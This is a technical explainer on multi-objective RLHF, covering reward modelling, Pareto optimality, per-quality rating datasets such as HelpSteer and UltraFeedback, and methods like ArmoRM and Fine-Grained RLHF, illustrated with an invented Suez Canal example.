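# Training Language Models on Several Preferences at Once: Helpfulness, Truthfulness and Verbosity in RLHF

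## Why one reward score is not enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices and outputs a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Standard RLHF gives each answer a single score, but people want an answer to do what they asked, make true claims, and be no longer than the question calls for. Multi-objective RLHF scores each of these qualities, called *objectives*, separately and trains on all the scores.

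Christiano and colleagues used RLHF in 2017 to train agents on Atari games from human choices between clips of play. From 2019, researchers applied it to language models, at first for tasks like summarising, and it became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of "post-training", the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and a further round of reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check.

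### From human choices to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method that most later work adapts. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model is a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It also serves as the fixed reference for everything that follows, denoted $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

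Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. To turn pairs into scores, the team trained a *reward model*: a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number $r(x,y)$ instead of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

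$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A gap of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

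The loss is close to zero when the winner already scores far above the loser, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model scores the loser higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every response's score changes nothing. The reason the winner won doesn't enter the loss, so a response that won because it was accurate and one that won because it looked thorough produce the same kind of training example.

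Finally, reinforcement learning raises the expected score, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy produces more responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase its reward.

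This problem has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by rearranging it to $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ and substituting that into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

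So the ideal trained model is the old model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. When two responses' scores differ by 1, only 73% of comparisons favor the higher-scoring one. Yet the optimum multiplies the odds of that response over the other by about 7 with $\beta = 0.5$, and by about 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. A modest preference in the ratings can therefore become a near-certainty in the model, even if the preference is mistaken.

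$Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, so it can't be computed for a language model, and practical methods only approximate the optimum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, samples responses, makes those that scored better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Rejection sampling generates many candidates and fine-tunes on those the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

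### What one score averages away

A single score can still improve several qualities together, as it did for InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. If every rater checked every claim and weighed accuracy against length exactly as users would, one score might work quite well.

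Someone has to decide how to weigh the criteria that a single reward score combines. Ouyang and colleagues report that their criteria sometimes conflicted. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on one order of priorities, and the finished models were tested against another. Once the choices have been combined into a single number, nobody can recover the priorities from it or change them without collecting new labels. The team also reports that the finished models still gave "long hedging answers to simple questions".

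Raters also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness, but some must come from people who weigh brevity or detail differently. A Bradley–Terry fit can't distinguish the two because it treats every disagreement as noise around one underlying score. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe the result as a model of average labeler preferences. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, object that the standard pipeline still commits to one average preference chosen by the developer, so the finished model cannot adapt when a user would trade some helpfulness for conciseness.

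### From three words to a vector of scores

The habit of naming the qualities separately goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and answers "as concisely and efficiently as possible". An honest one gives accurate information, and its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be right. Askell and colleagues chose the criteria partly because they were memorable, called them subtle and ambiguous, and expected the best behaviour to involve a compromise between them. Because this definition of helpfulness includes conciseness, a rater using it has to decide privately how to trade detail against length before giving any label.

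Two RLHF projects took up the "helpful, honest, harmless" formula in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues replaced honesty with truthfulness, because judging honesty requires comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they could not inspect. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept all three words as its definition of an aligned assistant, but describes its techniques as "just scratching the surface" of honesty.

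*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) traces multi-objective RLHF, which scores different preferences separately, to work that Wu and colleagues published in 2023. In the version that Zhou and colleagues describe, labelers give feedback on each dimension separately, and developers train a reward model for each one. They then train a range of language models, each with a different emphasis, and choose among them. One of the test datasets that Zhou and colleagues use, for long-form question answering, has labels for relevance, factuality and completeness as well as an overall preference.

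Formally, the single reward becomes a *reward vector* with one entry for each of $K$ objectives:

$$\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \big(r_1(x,y),\, r_2(x,y),\, \dots,\, r_K(x,y)\big)$$

A policy then has $K$ expected scores instead of one. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) writes them as a vector $\mathbf{J}(\pi) = (J_1(\pi), \dots, J_K(\pi))$, with the KL penalty included in each entry.

Vectors bring a difficulty that single numbers don't have. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, but $(4,1)$ and $(3,2)$ have no natural order. What survives is a weaker comparison. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

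$$J_k(\pi') \ge J_k(\pi) \;\text{ for all } k, \qquad J_k(\pi') > J_k(\pi) \;\text{ for some } k$$

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) defines a policy as *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. The outcomes of all such policies make up the *Pareto front*. A policy below the front could improve on at least one objective without getting worse on any other, but once it reaches the front, any gain on one objective means a loss on another.

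Training still needs a direction in which to update the model, so most methods turn the vector of scores back into one number at some point, usually with a weighted sum. This step is called *scalarization*, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it has no natural choice when human objectives conflict. Keeping the vector until then makes the trade-off an explicit setting that a developer can inspect and change without asking the raters again.

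### Four answers to one question

This example and its scores are invented. A user asks when the Suez Canal opened (the answer is 17 November 1869). A rater who looks up the facts scores four answers from 0 to 4 on three objectives. The third is concision rather than verbosity, so that higher is better in every column.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: several paragraphs of history, with the opening in 1867 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
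| B: one sentence with the correct date | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C: a few paragraphs of history, with the correct date | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D: "I don't know" | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Answer A scores 4 for helpfulness despite its error because it fully addresses the request, which is all that helpfulness measures here. The error lowers its truthfulness score instead.

C dominates A because it scores the same on helpfulness (4 each) and higher on truthfulness (4 against 1) and concision (1 against 0). A is never the better choice, whatever a user's priorities among these three. B does not dominate A, since it scores one point lower on helpfulness.

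None of the other three answers dominates another. C is more helpful than B but less concise. B is more helpful than D (3 against 1) but less concise (3 against 4), and C and D differ in the same way by a wider margin. B, C and D are therefore all on the front. D, "I don't know", is there because it makes no false claim and is very short, but hardly anyone who wanted the date would choose it over B. The front excludes dominated answers, but the best choice among the rest depends on the user. Someone who wants only the date will choose differently from someone writing an essay on the canal.

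Policies can be compared in the same way, using their average scores over many responses. A policy that gives a thorough answer like C half the time and abstains like D the other half averages $(2.5, 4, 2.5)$. A policy that always gives a short, correct answer like B averages $(3, 4, 3)$ and dominates the first policy.

A hurried rater, unlike the careful one, doesn't look up the date and takes length as a sign of effort. A and C seem equally accurate to this rater, who prefers A because it is longer. The rater also prefers A to B and D. If most raters work like this, the reward model learns to give its highest score to the one answer of the four that no informed user should want, and the optimum shifts probability towards it.

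Evidence that judges behave this way is easy to find, though some of it is old. *Style Over Substance* (2023) had human and machine judges compare answers with deliberate flaws and converted the results to Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. With GPT-4 as judge, answers containing several minor factual errors reached 1206, above short correct answers at 1096. Elo uses the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry, so a gap of 110 points implies that the faulty answer wins about 65% of the time and that its reward is about 0.63 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the faulty answer's odds over the correct one by roughly 560. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism. The crowd workers in the same study fact-checked little and inconsistently, while experts did better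 but still missed errors.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two biases that would favour A. Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add no information. Concreteness bias is a preference for specific details, such as citations, figures or an exact year, even when they are wrong.

A newer study, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), points the other way. Six judges graded answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Within any one question, longer answers tended to score higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the effect disappeared when the study compared two groups of writers. One group averaged about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, yet their mean scores were 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to a given question had scored well because they covered more of the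 rubric. The answers were short by a chatbot's standards, so the finding may not apply to answers that run for pages. Still, it suggests that judging doesn't inherently favor length, and that judges who know which qualities to look for can ignore it.

That is much of the case for separate scores, but it depends on the rater checking the facts. If the hurried rater filled in a truthfulness column without looking anything up, A would get a 4 there as well, and the reward vector would be as wrong as the single score.

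## Defining helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity, and collecting labels

Before any training, a team has to write down what each objective means and have raters apply the definitions to real responses.

### InstructGPT's labelling instructions

Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. For example, it answers the question the user meant to ask, and it doesn't ramble or repeat the question. A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a question rests on a false premise, the output should correct the premise rather than answer vaguely. Length is not a separate criterion, but a long-winded answer counts as less helpful.

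When the criteria conflict, the instructions tell labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks. Labelers should still prefer the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't a high-stakes one such as medical advice. In the Suez Canal example from the previous section, answer A, the long one with the wrong date, is one point more helpful than B, the correct single sentence, but three points less truthful, so the labeler should prefer B.

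For the training labels, labelers put helpfulness first, so A beats B. Ouyang and colleagues were exploring ways to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in training, mainly by having the model refuse some requests, but they worried that it would then refuse innocuous ones. They also revised the labeling instructions during the project, so even the training labels don't reflect one fixed definition.

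For each output, labelers gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. Then they ranked all the outputs for the prompt, with ties encouraged. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

### A separate column for each quality

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had people rate each response on five qualities. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 do similar ratings on a much larger scale. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the same team at NVIDIA as *HelpSteer*, had several people rate each response.

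| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 37,120 | 21,362 | 255,864 |
| Raters | about 200 people in the US | about 1,000 people in the US | GPT-4 |
| Raters per response | one | at least three | one model |
| Presentation | each response alone | two responses, one after the other | four responses together |
| Scale | 0–4 | 0–4 | 1–5 |
| Qualities | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | same as HelpSteer | instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |

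HelpSteer's closest label to truthfulness is correctness, which requires a response to make no mistakes and also to cover everything the instruction asked for. One example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. The first response only copies the passage's opening sentence. It introduces no errors but scores 1 out of 4 for correctness, presumably because most of the summary is missing.

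An answer of "I don't know" would score even lower. Under the guidelines, a response that doesn't attempt the task gets 0 for correctness, the same as a completely false one. A team that trains on these scores as truthfulness labels will therefore teach its model that abstaining is about as bad as making things up.

UltraFeedback defines these qualities differently. Truthfulness means that a response fits the instruction and real-world knowledge and doesn't contradict itself. Honesty means knowing what one doesn't know and expressing that uncertainty, so "I don't know" could score well on both. But Cui and colleagues define a helpful answer as both useful and correct, so a factual error can lower the helpfulness score as well as the truthfulness score. None of the four scores covers verbosity.

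To make GPT-4's ratings more consistent, Cui and colleagues gave it a written description of every score level, showed it all four responses at once and had it write a rationale for each score. A reward model they trained only on these ratings predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four other datasets, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model they tested. This is decent evidence that the ratings track people's overall preferences, but it doesn't test whether the truthfulness ratings are accurate. The HelpSteer team found such ratings hard to trust unless people had checked them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also raises the concern that the quality and consistency of AI ratings become harder to guarantee as the underlying models change.

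### Verbosity needs a target

HelpSteer's verbosity scale runs from 0 (as concise as possible) to 4 (very long or detailed). Raters judge a response against what the prompt calls for, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. For a yes/no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" plus a restatement and an explanation is verbose. A response can get a 4 for padding or rich detail.

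Neither end of this scale is good in itself. The Suez table avoided the problem by scoring concision and assuming that more of it is better, which is why "I don't know" got full marks in that column. A more sensible reward measures the distance from a target:

$$r_{\text{verb}}(x,y) = -\,\lvert v(x,y) - v^* \rvert$$

Here $v$ is the verbosity rating and $v^*$ is the level the developer or user wants. If we flip the concision scores, the four answers have verbosity 4 (A), 1 (B), 3 (C) and 0 (D). For someone who wants the date and little else, a target of 1 gives B a reward of 0, D −1, C −2 and A −3. For someone writing an essay, a target of 3 gives C a reward of 0, A −1, B −2 and D −3. The labels are the same in both cases, so the team can collect them once and choose targets later.

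The HelpSteer team didn't do this by default. They trained a model to follow requested ratings and, in most tests, requested a 4 on all five qualities, including verbosity. Raising the requested verbosity did lengthen the average response, from 422 to 1,125 characters.

Existing preference data can't supply a universal target either. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared response pairs from 17 datasets. Choosing the more correct response matched the labels more than half the time in every dataset. Choosing the more verbose response matched them 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset built with GPT-4, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A length preference learned from one of these two datasets would therefore fit the other poorly.

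### Labels that move together

To show how much the qualities differ, the table gives each one's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column shows how well HelpSteer2's raters agreed after filtering, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
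|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Squaring the correlation between two ratings gives the share of variance in one that the other explains. In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains about 73% of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report the same 73% for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity combined, so the last three add almost nothing beyond correctness. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89%.

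Raters find correct answers helpful, which is reassuring, but it means a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 could give nearly the same score for correctness as for helpfulness and still look accurate. A linear prediction of one score from the other is typically off by about 0.4 points on a five-level scale. The model sees few answers that are helpful but false, or true but useless, and it would need those examples to learn to distinguish correctness from helpfulness.

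The two scores overlap partly because correctness is defined to include completeness. Another likely cause is that the same person gives both scores, so a good impression of the response can raise both. With a kappa of 0.79 between individual raters, an average of three should have a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' errors in the two scores were independent, the scores could hardly correlate above 0.92, yet they correlate at 0.94. This is only weak evidence of shared errors, because kappa isn't quite the right statistic for this calculation.

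A team can also create the missing examples by editing answers. Changing the date in a good long answer to a wrong one produces a pair like C and A, which differ in truth but have the same length. Shortening a correct answer while keeping it true produces a pair like C and B.

*AMoPO* (2025), which presents a method for training on several preferences, found that helpfulness and correctness scores rise together. It concluded that when correctness is hard to raise directly, a developer might raise helpfulness instead. The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because it describes only responses that existing models wrote. Training on helpfulness can produce more answers like A, which would break the correlation.

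Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Better guidelines probably contributed, but we can't tell how much from these figures, because the prompts and models also changed. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that length influenced raters less. The raters did have a reason to resist its influence, because in the same sitting they also compared the two responses under rules that penalised needless length. But HelpSteer's responses averaged 497 characters and were often terse, so a longer one may have contained more of what the user needed, whereas HelpSteer2's averaged 1,493. A correlation near zero can also hide a preference for medium length, because the low ratings for responses that are too short and too long cancel out.

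### What raters say decided their choice

The comparisons from those sittings became a separate dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters chose the better of two responses, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. The guidelines put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses tied on everything else, raters were to choose the shorter one.

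The team had a language model record which qualities each justification discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8%. Length barely correlates with helpfulness, even though raters mentioned it this often. This could be because they praise detail in one answer and complain about padding in another.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the series, links 49.4% of justifications to correctness and 31.2% to verbosity, but it uses a keyword search to do so. A keyword search of the earlier justifications found correctness in only 12.9%, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend.

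A more basic weakness of justifications is that a rater swayed by length without noticing will cite some other reason. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested directly for the effect of length. Raters compared outputs of different quality levels and tended to prefer the better one. The researchers then regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs so that the response that had been longer was now the shorter one, and had returning raters judge again. They estimate, under an assumption about how the two rounds relate, that about 66% of the raters' original advantage over chance was associated with length.

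Asking people for their priorities in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares stated priorities with what people reward, 33 participants each gave the same rating to all seven items about what mattered to them. A developer can't rank these participants' priorities from their answers.

### Smaller questions and AI raters

Some newer projects ask raters about specific faults before asking for an overall judgment. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, raters tick one box if a response leaks something sensitive and another if it misses something relevant. They then choose between two responses, or select "unsure", and explain why. An AI-written comparison appears only after they submit, so it can't influence their first answer.

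The same layout would suit the three objectives here. One box could mark a false claim, another a missing part of the answer, and a third material the user didn't need. HelpSteer's correctness column combines the first two. Separating them would let a team treat an incomplete answer differently from a false one.

AI raters can fill in such boxes cheaply, and fixed rules can then turn the answers into preferences. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) examines such a system for safety data. Anyone can rerun the rules and get the same labels, but the labels may still be wrong, since the AI's agreement with a human panel varied by attribute. Misreading a prompt also affects the labels for every response to it. For verbosity, an AI rater that mistakes a quick question for an essay request would shift the target length for all the candidate answers.

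Missing labels can also be a problem. On eight items, the AI model wrote a refusal or a supportive message instead of the attributes the system needed, and these failures were concentrated in prompts about self-harm. A team that drops failed items may lose a whole type of prompt without noticing.

### Ratings or pairs

Pairwise comparisons take less time than rubrics. In *JudgmentBench*, the median times were 1.92 and 4.73 minutes, respectively. Comparisons also capture finer differences. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

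Ratings and pairwise preferences seem to work about equally well for training a reward model on overall quality. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses, trained models on them, and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on preferences gave 93.7. These small gaps are weak evidence that any of the methods is better, because the team also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report.

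*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, favors pairs for a different reason. In HelpSteer3 data, a simple choice between two responses contained most of the information needed to recover raters' combined preference, and scores and comments added only a little. But the test measured how well each label recovers an overall preference, which is what a pair already records. It didn't measure how well a label separates truthfulness from helpfulness, and the survey notes that more specific goals need richer feedback.

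An overall choice is least reliable when each response is better in a different way, as with A and B. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters then base their judgement on whichever quality stands out. The paper recommends rating each quality separately or, if that isn't possible, telling raters explicitly how to weigh them. A team could also keep the speed of pairwise comparison by asking a separate question for each objective, such as which response is more accurate and which is closer to the right length.

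The labeling scheme must also either allow or forbid ties. HelpSteer2-Preference banned them to make raters compare responses more carefully, but 22% of the samples still averaged out to no preference and were discarded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that forced answers can hide real uncertainty. When each objective is labeled separately, a tie is useful information. If responses B and C are equally accurate, a rater forced to choose the more truthful one will probably pick whichever looks better for some other reason.

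### Who rates, and what they check

Having one rater score every objective is cheaper, because reading the response is much of the work. Using separate raters should reduce the influence of one score on another, since someone who only checks claims doesn't need to like the answer. Raters could also specialise, and those who judge only length wouldn't need to know the subject. None of these datasets includes a comparison of the two arrangements, so a sensible first step is to have separate raters relabel a small sample and see whether the correlation between scores falls.

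Using more raters per response also helps, though about half of all the annotations collected for HelpSteer2 were left out of the dataset. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.71 after the team clarified edge cases, removed unreliable raters and kept the three closest ratings for each response. It reached 0.79 once they dropped responses on which raters still disagreed widely. Some of that gain came simply from deleting disagreements. Even so, the same base model scored 88.8 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 when trained on the larger HelpSteer.

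Raters can agree and still be wrong, though, as when three raters accept an incorrect date because none of them looked it up. HelpSteer's guidelines define correctness in detail but contain no instruction to look anything up. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include an instruction to search the internet when unsure, which doesn't help when a response states an error confidently and no rater doubts it. The HelpSteer2 team also removed prompts containing code because their raters lacked the expertise to judge them.

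Raters can check claims most easily when the task includes the source. Many of HelpSteer's prompts included a reference text, so raters could compare a summary with the original. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where a rater often has to find a source first. A team that can't check every response can at least have raters record whether they checked the claims and against what, and train the truthfulness objective only on labels for the responses they checked.

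## Training a reward model for each objective

Human labels cover a fixed set of responses, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones, and each new response needs a reward vector. A team can train a separate reward model for each objective, train one model with several outputs, have a language model grade against a rubric, or write a program that checks the response. It can also combine these methods, for example by using a program to count tokens and a trained model to score helpfulness.

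### Separate models or several outputs

The most direct approach is to train a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each objective. Pairs labeled for accuracy train a truthfulness model, pairs labeled for how well they do what the user asked train a helpfulness model, and so on. Meta did this for Llama 2, with one model for helpfulness and one for safety. Developers can train each model on its own dataset and replace one without changing the others. The drawback is having to run $K$ models on every response.

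If the labels are ratings, one model can predict them all. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $f_\theta(x,y)$, called features, and a linear layer $W$ turns the features into $K$ predicted ratings. Training minimises the squared error against the raters' scores $\mathbf{s}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, W) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,\mathbf{s})}\,\big\lVert W^\top f_\theta(x,y) - \mathbf{s} \big\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(w_k^\top f_\theta(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

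One pass through the model gives a score for every objective. Regression also preserves the size of the difference between two ratings, which is lost when ratings are converted into pairs, because a 5 against a 1 is then treated the same as a 3 against a 2.

But a model trained with squared error can use anything that helps predict a rating, including the prompt itself. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how much of the variance in HelpSteer2's ratings lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was 0.64 for complexity and 0.02 for helpfulness. A model's complexity score can therefore look accurate just because the model recognises prompts that call for complicated answers, and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Verbosity has a similar problem in the original HelpSteer, where the share was 0.46. Bradley–Terry training avoids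 this because it uses the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels.

Ratings are also scarcer than preference pairs. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* combines the two kinds of data in a single network. One output, for overall preference, is trained on pairs, the others, for individual attributes, are trained on ratings, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the attribute outputs scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for a model trained on the ratings alone. Sharing a network also improved the overall-preference output, whose score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 in a 2-billion-parameter model.

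The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. This guarantee is limited because a response can reach a given average by being helpful but wrong. The plain average also includes verbosity, so a long-winded answer gets credit for its length.

### ArmoRM step by step

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a model that combines separate ratings into a single number.

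"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" starts with a Llama-3 8B reward model already trained on ordinary preference pairs. It freezes that model and fits a linear layer with 19 outputs on top, using ratings from eight datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. All ratings are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Most responses have ratings from only one dataset, so the loss for each response covers only the ratings it has. HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness remain separate outputs because different raters applied different rubrics.

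Freezing the model reduced the compute for this step enough that it ran on an ordinary CPU. But the truthfulness output can only use information already in the frozen features, which came from training on overall preferences.

Most of the outputs turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}(r_i',\, r_{\text{verb}}) = 0$$

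They measured the correlation on UltraFeedback responses. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be $\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verb}})/\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verb}})$, the slope of a line that predicts $r_i$ from verbosity. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, so the slope formula doesn't apply exactly.

Finally, a small "gating" network reads the prompt, but not the response, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum:

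$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

The gating network was trained on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss applied to $\beta R$, where $\beta$ is a learned scaling factor that started at 100. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.

We can run the Suez answers through a two-output version. Dividing the earlier scores by 4 puts them between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for truthfulness.

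| Answer | Adjusted helpfulness | Adjusted truthfulness | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, wrong date | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| B: one correct sentence | 0.65 | 0.975 | 0.845 | 0.715 |
| C: long, correct | 0.70 | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| D: "I don't know" | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A was more helpful than B before the correction but is slightly less helpful after it, because A was the most verbose answer. B wins narrowly when truthfulness has more weight, and C wins when helpfulness does. With $\beta = 100$, even B's lead of 0.01 over C implies that raters would choose B about 73% of the time.

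Weights that depend on the prompt are better than fixed ones because safety can count for a lot when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and for little when a user wants help with algebra. A developer can also read the weights. But the gating network learned to set them by predicting raters' overall choices, so it will give truthfulness a low weight if the raters didn't check facts. A developer with different priorities can discard the gating network and set the weights for the 19 outputs directly.

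The verbosity correction is also fairly crude. Even when reward and length have zero correlation across a whole dataset, the reward can still favour long answers on some prompts and short ones on others. The subtraction penalises detail the user asked for as heavily as padding.

### Fine-Grained RLHF: scoring parts of an answer

A single truthfulness score for a ten-sentence answer doesn't show which sentences are false. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer questions from supplied passages and crowd workers mark the individual errors. Workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also noted missing information.

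The team trained a reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives $+1$ or $-1$ to each sub-sentence (roughly, the text between commas), and the factuality model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model learned from pairs and gives the whole answer one score. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = w_{\text{rel}}\sum_{j} R_{\text{rel}}(x,y,j) + w_{\text{fact}}\sum_{j} R_{\text{fact}}(x,y,j) + w_{\text{comp}}\, R_{\text{comp}}(x,y)$$

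PPO receives each reward at the end of the text it judges, so the signal applies to that text. Labeling took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking whole answers. The labels were also easier to learn from than the rankings. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a model trained on overall preferences predicted those preferences 57.2% of the time.

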